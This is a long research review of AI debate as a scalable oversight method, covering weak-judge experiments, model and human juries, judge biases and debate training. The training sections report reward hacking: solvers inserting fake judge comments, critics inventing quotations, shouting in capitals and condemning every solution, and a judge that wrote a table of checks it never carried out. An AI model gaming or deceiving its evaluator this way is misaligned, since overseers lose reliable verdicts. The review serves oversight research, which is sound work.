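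The main results come from four copies of one model. When Xie and colleagues mixed the answering models, the groups did worse than three identical models in three of four comparisons. They suggest that different models have more trouble reaching an equilibrium. In the group of large models, though, the mixture replaced two copies of the strongest model with weaker ones, which could explain the drop by itself. Letting the models read one another's answers improved performance by 1.1% and used 42.4% more tokens.

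## Can a weaker judge tell which debater is right?

A weaker judge can tell which debater is right when one of them supplies evidence that the judge lacks but can check, such as a passage from a text the judge has not read or an input that makes a program fail. When the judge already has all the evidence, debate has helped some judges, made no difference to others and misled a few. Proofs about judged debate mostly assume that the judge's final verdict is correct, and the experiments behind these findings test that assumption. Their debaters had no special training in debate.

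### Making a judge who knows less

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses a long report on public policy or scientific experiments as an example of work that needs oversight, because such a report is hard to grade for anyone who doesn't understand the science. But an experimenter needs to know the right answers to score the judges, so the experiment has to use questions that somebody can already answer and artificially put the judge at a disadvantage.

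One way to make the judge weaker is to hide a text from it, as Khan and colleagues did with their science-fiction stories. The gap in knowledge is then large and easy to control, but debate may help only because the debaters give the judge evidence from the text. Another way is to show the judge and debaters the same material and use a weaker model as the judge. This is closer to the real problem, although the weaker model may already know the answer or may be unable to follow the argument. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment that combined both methods, with a smaller model as the judge and an adjustable gap in its knowledge.

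### Three studies and why they disagree

In the first experiments with a text hidden from the judges, both debaters and judges were human, and debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Human judges were right in 84% of the debates and did significantly worse in consultancies, where they heard only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in those consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy.

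Khan and colleagues then got good results from models. In their main test, both debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument and used the one that a rating model scored as most persuasive.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap for model judges. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but a more persuasive consultant made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament of 20 debaters built from four language models, in which no debater faced itself and opponents could come from different developers. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for better debaters.

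Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the benefit of debate depended on hiding a text from the judge. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro as debaters and four judge models of varying strength. On the three tasks with a hidden text, judges did better with debate than without help, but no better than judges who could read the text. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none. Much of the difference from the earlier result arises because a judge who already has the evidence gains nothing from having it quoted.

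Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right only 50% of the time. If the consultant instead chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested "open" versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters defends the answer it prefers. In open consultancy, the judge was as easily convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. In open debate, where a second debater argued against the choice, the judge was slightly worse at accepting right choices and much better at rejecting wrong ones.

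*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of both sides in a debate about common misconceptions. The judge's performance rose with its general ability, while the debaters' performance stayed constant.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both the hidden text and the assigned answers. A proposer writes a solution and defends it, and a critic, which is a second copy of the same model, decides for itself whether to agree. The judge, a weaker model from the same developer in every pairing, sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, and then decides whether the solution is right. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 grid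 puzzles, all with solutions that a computer can check.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "right" and one for "wrong". Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that were correct with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that received it. If 60% of the solutions are right, a judge that calls every solution right has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

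The scores below come from a later update of the team's online write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | First critique only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
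| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings and made no reliable difference in the last two. It raised accuracy in those three by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 percentage points, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The number of right solutions they rejected changed little. The size of the gain can depend on how the judge's prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points of macro-F1 instead of 14, because the simpler prompt improved the judge's results in consultancy.

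The first critique accounted for almost all of the improvement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw no rebuttals agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. A user who only needs a verdict could therefore stop after one critique.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. First, the critic must be better at marking solutions than the judge working alone. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge. Being better at marking solutions than at writing them isn't enough, because the critic had that advantage in all five pairings. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' written reasoning to find what share of correct verdicts rested on the judge's own checking. In the successful pairings, this share was at least 88% with or without a critic. In the unsuccessful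 pairings, it fell from 82% to 31% for the gpt-oss judge and from 67% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge when a critic was added. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example of each outcome. One problem was to construct a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, s. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the root. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tested n = 3 and s = 3. The minimum for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so no such tree exists, and the judge rejected the program.

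In the second example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge confidently rejected the objection after writing a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the program contained no such case.

It is less certain that the successful judges used their own judgement. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's, so accepting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The figures for checking also cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what the judges did when they were misled. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is due to question difficulty, since critics make their mistakes on the harder questions. Even so, the researchers suspect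 in their later write-up that the judges often just accepted the critic's view.

When the researchers added mathematics, debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. One of those gains is doubtful. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only brought the score back to about where it was without either. The gains in the first three rows of the table don't have this problem, because the judge there also scored higher with debate than with the solution alone.

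A commenter on the write-up objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, so the procedure is a structured way of grading rather than a test of debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version was not adversarial. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards balanced verdicts. In reply, the researchers recalculated the results with Youden's J, which scores random verdicts at zero even when many of them are correct, and all five gains remained significant.

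### People who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges had no strong views about the stories, but real supervisors often have views about what they are judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Reading a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. The gain was larger for people who started with mainstream beliefs (15.2%) than for sceptics (4.7%).

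A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, involved 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about their subject. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words.

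After people read a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Among those who heard a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. But the debate group started below 50%, so if the debate had only left people unsure and guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The final figure is therefore more informative than the size of the rise, and it means that more than four in ten people still chose the false statement. Confidence was some guide to accuracy, as 74% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct.

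The model judges started from a much higher level, probably because the facts were in their training data.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, had answered most of the questions correctly beforehand, but its accuracy fell close to chance after it read two skilled arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives a judge missing information and less well when the judge has to revise a belief. That would explain why their model judges gained so much less than Khan and colleagues' model judges, which could not have known what was in the hidden story.

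To imitate people with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed the judge models to hold a false view of the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of these results may reflect how a model weighs conflicting instructions.

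Human judges can also look competent by deferring to an AI that is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered hard questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who could only chat with it scored 69%. Those who also saw a short argument for each answer scored 73%, so a one-turn debate gave them no advantage over accepting the model's answer. In the main experiment, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A fair test of human oversight therefore has to compare a judge's score with the score they would get by always agreeing with the AI.

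### Letting the debaters settle it themselves

Most of these debates were free-form, so the debaters could argue as they liked within a word limit. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to fixed-position debate. Two models with different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each of up to five turns, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the exchange and decides.

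One pair of debaters was OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the debaters disagreed and exactly one of them was right.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
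| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Always following the stronger debater | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Averaged over both pairs, disagreement resolution scored 62.1% and standard debate 49.2%. Since one of the two debaters was always right, choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. The arguments in the standard debates therefore gave the judges no measurable help in choosing between the answers. These judges did far better than a judge working alone, but only because the debaters had reduced a long list of options to two.

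The judge contributes little to the better score of disagreement resolution. The debaters reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Resolution, as Jiang and colleagues call it, is therefore close to peer debate with a judge who approves the outcome. It can be a good way to find an answer, particularly with GLM and Kimi, where it beat the stronger model alone. It is weak as oversight, because the judge would almost always accept a falsehood that both models agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith. When they tried judges of different strengths with GPT-4o and Claude, the cooperative method was 6.3 points ahead with the weakest judges, but standard debate was about 3 points ahead with stronger ones.

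### Biases of model judges

Model judges have known biases that affect their verdicts regardless of the arguments. They tend to prefer longer answers, favour a particular position on the page, and rate their own output too highly. Equal word limits control the length bias, and judging each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, evens out the position bias. But swapping the order doesn't make the judge more accurate. A judge that always picks the second speaker will be right in one of the two orders, so it averages 50%. It is more useful to count a verdict that changes with the order as undecided.

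Elasky and colleagues always placed the critic's speech after the proposer's when both spoke in the same round. A judge that favours the later speech would lean towards the critic, which could partly explain why judges followed the critic so closely.

Favouritism matters most when the debaters are different models. If both are copies of one model, a judge that favours that model's style favours both sides equally. If only one debater is from the same model family as the judge, the judge may favour its style or share the misconception behind its arguments. Using a judge from a third developer avoids this family relationship but leaves the other two biases. It also only partly removes shared errors, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

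The results of Jiang and colleagues allow a rough check of whether a judge favours a debater from its own developer. GPT-4o mini judged debates between GPT-4o and Claude, and GPT-4o was right on only 30.7% to 39.7% of the questions. A judge that always sided with GPT-4o would have had the same scores. GPT-4o mini scored 63.9% and 68.3% on two of the question sets, so it did not always side with GPT-4o. On the third and hardest set it scored 34.7%, close to GPT-4o's 36.4%, while Gemma, whose developer had no model in the debate, scored 44.3%. The two judges also differ in ability, so the comparison can't isolate favouritism. A proper test would require equally skilled judges from each debater's developer and from a third developer.

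A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggested that a critic and a judge from the same developer might miss the same errors. The researchers thought this likely and planned to test judges from other developers.

### A jury instead of a judge

People have systematic biases too. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies them as a weak point of debate. If a judge makes the same kind of error every time, a dishonest debater can win by exploiting it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata explore this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues summarise, and suggest that a jury with varied members might reduce the risk.

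Variety among jurors matters because a majority vote corrects only the errors that most jurors don't share. If three jurors are each wrong about 100 of 10,000 claims and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only three. But a debater who can steer the argument towards any claim needs only one that the jury gets wrong. So even a varied jury is safe only if those three claims are hard to find or hard to steer the argument towards.

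Carro and colleagues' data support part of the proposal. When they pooled the verdicts of people who had read a debate, a simple vote was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time, the best result in the study. Single judges were right 57.6% of the time. Discussing the debate before a final verdict did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The votes came from a reanalysis of existing answers, and the groups started from slightly higher accuracy than the single judges, so the advantage of voting is uncertain.

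Carro and colleagues gave some members of their model juries a true belief about the subject and others a false one. Juries made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 behaved as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted for judges who share a bias. Voting did not significantly improve on the members' starting accuracy, and juries of seven did not do significantly better than juries of three. Discussion made the copies conform, and in juries of seven, members in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5% of the time) than a wrong one (8.6%). When the researchers forced juries of three to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

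Mixed juries combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In juries of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority members gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% against 11.1%). This is the best evidence so far that variety helps a jury. But Carro and colleagues also gave the members of mixed juries different personas, so the different models may not be the cause. They did not test voting in mixed juries, although voting had worked better than discussion for people. The debaters defended assigned statements and never searched for the jury's weak spots, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixed jury would fare against a debater that searched for them.

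### An audit to run first

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the judge and critic before relying on debate for a new kind of question. The user collects a small set of answers known to be right or wrong. The judge marks them without help, and the critic marks the same answers. If the critic does no better than the judge, debate is unlikely to improve the verdicts, even with extra rounds.

The set of answers has to be large enough to show a difference between the critic and the judge. Suppose the critic marks 85 of 100 answers correctly and the judge 75, with only the critic right on 15 and only the judge right on 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Detecting a gap of two or three percentage points would require a much larger set. The critic and judge should also have balanced error rates, because a critic that objects to everything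 would catch every wrong answer but also reject every right one.

Next, the user runs some short debates and reads the judge's reasoning to see whether it checks the critic's claims. A judge that does will trace the critic's example through the program, redo the sum or look up the clause. Otherwise, it will restate both positions and choose one, or, like the gpt-oss judge, produce a table of checks that it never carried out. The most useful transcripts are those where the critic was wrong, and if there are too few, the user can plant some false objections. If the judge accepts these as readily as true ones, the critic is effectively deciding the outcome, so the verdict can be trusted only as far as the critic is honest.

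## What changes when models are trained to win debates?

Training models to win debates can make their answers more accurate, but it also teaches them to exploit the judge. The original proposal was to train the debaters, but most of those in the previous section had not been trained on verdicts, so their judges faced only the persuasive habits the models already had. A judge that copes well with untrained debaters may do much worse once debaters have learned from many thousands of verdicts what it rewards.

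### How a small error becomes a target

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely, whether a judge or a program gives the scores. If the model gets a high score by fooling the judge, training reinforces that output just as it would a correct one.

Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong solutions, but 60% of those that contain the phrase "by a well-known theorem". If one solution in a thousand contains the phrase, this weakness barely affects the judge's overall error rate. But solutions with the phrase score better during training. If each round of training doubles the odds that the model uses it, the phrase appears in about half of all solutions after ten rounds and in 99% after seventeen. By then, the unchanged judge accepts almost 60% of wrong solutions.

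Researchers call this reward hacking. An opponent in a debate could prevent it by pointing out that the theorem does not apply. But the opponent learns from the same verdicts, so it may discover its own phrases that sway the judge.

### A solver and a critic trained together

The largest test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using one set of weights for both the solver, which wrote solutions, and the critic, which attacked them. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that the team never updated. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

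In the main version of the debate, the solver writes a solution, the critic writes one critique, and the judge decides whether the solver's final answer is right. Both players can reason privately first. The judge gives eight separate verdicts, and the solver's reward, r, is the share in its favour. The critic receives 1 − r, so if six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The answer key does not affect these rewards and was used only to measure the effects of training.

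In the first of two comparisons, the solver trained alone with the same judge, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In the second, it also trained alone, but a program rewarded it for matching the answer key, which approximates the best result a judge could produce.

| Training | Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Judge | 3 | 72.63% |
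| Solver and critic | Judge | 4 | 74.74% |
| Solver alone | Answer key | 1 | 77.30% |

Training with the answer key reached 77.30%, and training with the judge alone reached 72.63%, a gap of 4.67 points. Debate training reached 74.74%, which is 2.11 points above the judge alone and about 45% of the gap, the paper's headline figure. That gain is fairly secure, but the percentage is less so because the answer-key score comes from a single run. If the true peak with the answer key were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same 2.11 points would be 66% of the gap.

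When the solver trained alone, its accuracy fell after the peak even as its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference is more important because someone training a model on questions without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, and so cannot know when to stop.

### What happened to the judge

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. If the judge accepts a right and b wrong solutions, and rejects c right and d wrong ones, then

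MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 70 of them, along with 10 of the 25 wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.58. If it later accepts 74 right and 22 wrong solutions, its MCC drops to 0.24, while the solver's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96.

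The judge's MCC declined steadily when the solver trained alone, but held up much longer when the solver trained with a critic. The solver trained alone used crude tricks, inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. The rate of this behaviour reached about 90% less than a third of the way through training. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

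In another experiment, the team trained on only a fifth of the problems. Skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. The researchers suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs different mathematics. If so, a few exploitable questions in a training set could teach a model to exploit the judge on any question.

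The solver also trained more slowly in the two-player condition, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and only half of each batch trained the solver. Part of the judge's longer resistance may therefore come from slower training rather than from the critic's objections. Slower training is a less plausible explanation for the higher peak, though a lower learning rate can sometimes cause that too.

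The team also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The solver then fooled it sooner. Adding a third turn, in which the solver answers the critique, raised accuracy under the weakened judge nearly to that of the shorter debate under the normal judge. The normal judge gained nothing from this rebuttal, presumably because it was already judging well without one.

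### When the critic overpowers the judge

These results depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The critic had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards longer texts. It also had the advantage of seeing the solution before attacking it, while the solver had to prepare for any attack.

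Even with the limit, the critic was sometimes dishonest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but later stopped, because agreeing earned it no reward. It pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but also quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. The team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes critiques that insisted, in bold type and capitals, that the solution had a catastrophic flaw.

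The researchers tolerate this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who has to make the strongest case whatever the facts. On this view, a dishonest critic does no harm as long as right answers still earn more than wrong ones. If a bullying critic leaves the judge accepting only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, the solver still earns five times as much on average for a right solution. But if the judge rejects everything, both kinds earn zero and the solver has nothing to learn from.

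That distinction helps explain the results of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Their solver also became more accurate. With a weak judge, its accuracy fell between that of a solver trained alone against the same judge and that of one trained on known answers. But their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of their debate, it would first call the solution correct and then condemn it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver kept improving.

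| | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the untrained Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Easier set, largely solved at the start |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, over 500 words |
| Judge's accuracy | Held up for longer than without a critic | Fell as the critic learned |

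*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes much of the contrast to the problems used. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. A critic had little left to learn about finding real mistakes. The DeepMind team also used more capable models and updated all of their weights.

The length of the critiques probably matters at least as much, although neither experiment isolates its effect. Without a word limit, the DeepMind critic behaved much like the one that Wells and colleagues describe. Both critics spoke last in the main debates, so speaking order cannot explain the difference. The two experiments therefore agree more than they first appear to. An unrestrained critic learns to hack the judge, and the DeepMind team expects this to happen by default. A word limit is a crude remedy, since some real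 errors take more than 150 words to explain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* lists the exploitation of judges as an open problem for debate training.

### Does the critic have to learn?

The first success with debate training came two years earlier and provided little evidence that attacking the other side's argument mattered. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo tuned on human verdicts. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and the training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that speaker's side at the end of the debate.

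After training, the share of debates that the model won against its other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, even though the rewards did not use an answer key. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve the judge's accuracy. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant tended to quote less and repeat itself. Debaters' win rates under this judge and under one they had never trained against had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

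But Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches from two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without having seen the other's speech. The judge was right 75% of the time, against 77% for debates and 68% for a single consultant. One-turn debates, which allow no reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, and hardly any from rebuttal. In this experiment, though, the judge mainly needed quotations from a hidden text, and a critic can contribute more when the task is to find a faulty step.

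Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined that kind of task in 2026 with a stand-in for training called best-of-n selection. A model writes n answers, and the one that the judge scores highest becomes the final answer. This favours whatever the judge likes, as training would, but leaves the weights alone. If the n answers are random draws from a pool of N, ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of ending up with the answer at rank k is

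(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers in the pool, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The group reversed the formula for the critic, favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating of a solution. It could then increase the optimisation pressure on either player separately.

Both players were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main tests, and a smaller Qwen model judged them on 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. In programming, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Optimizing the critic by selecting its strongest critiques made no measurable difference, as an ordinary critic with a suitable prompt did equally well.

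The DeepMind team's preliminary runs suggest the opposite. A solver paired with critics that did not learn did no better than it had alone, and sometimes did worse. *RLAC* (2025), which trains a text generator against a critic and uses an external checker to settle the facts, also reports better results with a critic that keeps learning. Its generator produced 21.6 correct facts with a trained critic and 17.8 with a fixed one. A slightly larger share of the facts was correct with the fixed critic, but only because the generator wrote fewer facts.

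Differences in the amount of pressure on the solver may explain the disagreement. Over a long training run, a solver can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, just as it can with a fixed judge. Choosing the best of ten or twenty answers gives far less opportunity to exploit those gaps. Arcadia Alignment accepts that more pressure on the solver might bring out a benefit from training the critic. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it cannot carry a trick from one problem to the next. The DeepMind solver came to fool its judge so consistently by reusing tricks in this way. And with so few problems, a small benefit from a better critic would have been indistinguishable from noise.

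### Equilibria that training may not find

A theorem can establish that a game has an honest equilibrium without showing how players could reach it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time, but two players who keep adjusting to each other's latest habits can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. The DeepMind team looked for such cycles by having solvers play against critics from slightly earlier and later stages of training, and found no clear sign of them. Both players improved at first, and their results against each other were fairly steady after about 40% of the run. These results suggest that training was stable, but a stable pair of strategies can still include a critic that argues with emphatic language.

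Guan and Hou tried to train players for the prover-estimator protocol, in which the estimator assigns probabilities to claims instead of naming the false one. Both players started as copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and then trained with separate weights on questions about long stories. Larger models checked the final claims. The estimator learned after every round from the gap between its probabilities and the checkers' verdicts, and the prover after every fifth round from its rewards.

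The paper's abstract reports that the players fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. The detailed results look more like a failure to learn anything. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a larger 3B model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout.

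Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn, and that small models are not the whole explanation. The mismatch is plausible. In the earlier example with three levels of claims, the theory guaranteed an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/256. If errors and luck made the payoff of a single debate vary by about half a point, it would take about 65,000 debates for the average to be two standard errors above zero, so the advantage could be far too small for a short training run to learn.

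The evidence for the second half is weak. A model that cannot break a claim into relevant parts isn't playing the game the theorem describes, so its failure is little evidence of where capable players would end up. Runs with 3B and 8B models gave similar results, but these models are still small, and the debates had few levels. The estimator also learned to predict the checkers' verdicts instead of learning to win points from the prover, as the protocol requires. The experiment shows that the existence of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that models will learn it, but stronger models might still learn this one.

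### Opponents with separate weights

In nearly all of these experiments, one model played both sides. Guan and Hou gave the players separate weights, but both started from the same point. None of the experiments trained debaters from different developers against each other, so most claims about such a contest are inferences.

The main advantage of a critic from another developer would be that its blind spots differ from the solver's, though the overlap in errors across developers limits this benefit. A critic with the solver's own weights probably shares its mistakes, and training rewards it for finding them only if the objection wins. But a critic from another developer would not correct the judge's weaknesses. Both models would still be learning what the judge rewards, and two different models might together find more of those weaknesses than one would.

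Separate weights also let each player specialise. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate trainable weights for cooperating models built on the same base model. The models with separate weights learned faster and usually reached a higher peak, though some got worse afterwards. When three models answered mathematics questions and a fourth combined their answers, the mid-sized models reached 50.9% with separate weights and 46.5% with shared ones. This was partly because a role with short outputs had a disproportionate influence on the shared weights, and correcting for this closed the gap. A debate with long solutions and 100-word critiques could have the same imbalance if the players share weights, though competing models may behave differently from cooperating ones.

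Keeping the contest even would be harder with two separate models than with one model playing both sides. Whatever a single model learns about mathematics helps both sides, so neither can fall far behind in knowledge. If one of two separate models becomes much stronger, both learn little from the contest because each gets the same score on nearly every attempt. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is 0.25 when each side wins half the time, but about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time.

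*TraceForge* (2026) encountered a related problem outside debate when it trained a generator to imitate another model's reasoning and a critic to tell the imitations from the originals. The first critic was smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, it found superficial clues that separated the two kinds of text, so it scored well on new examples but gave the generator nothing useful to learn. *TraceForge* then used a critic at least as large as the generator, and stopped its initial training once it could tell the texts apart by a modest margin, so that it would not start out unbeatable. The same precaution might work for debaters of unequal skill.

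Another option is to reward the critic for being right instead of for winning. In *MADA-RL* (2026), critics read several models' answers and then give their own. The main part of a critic's learning signal is twice the difference between its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the average score of the models it read. If the critic is right, this part is 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5 when only a quarter of those models were right, and 0 when all of them were. The signal therefore doesn't reward inventing objections. But it requires known answers, and training with a judge is meant to work without them.

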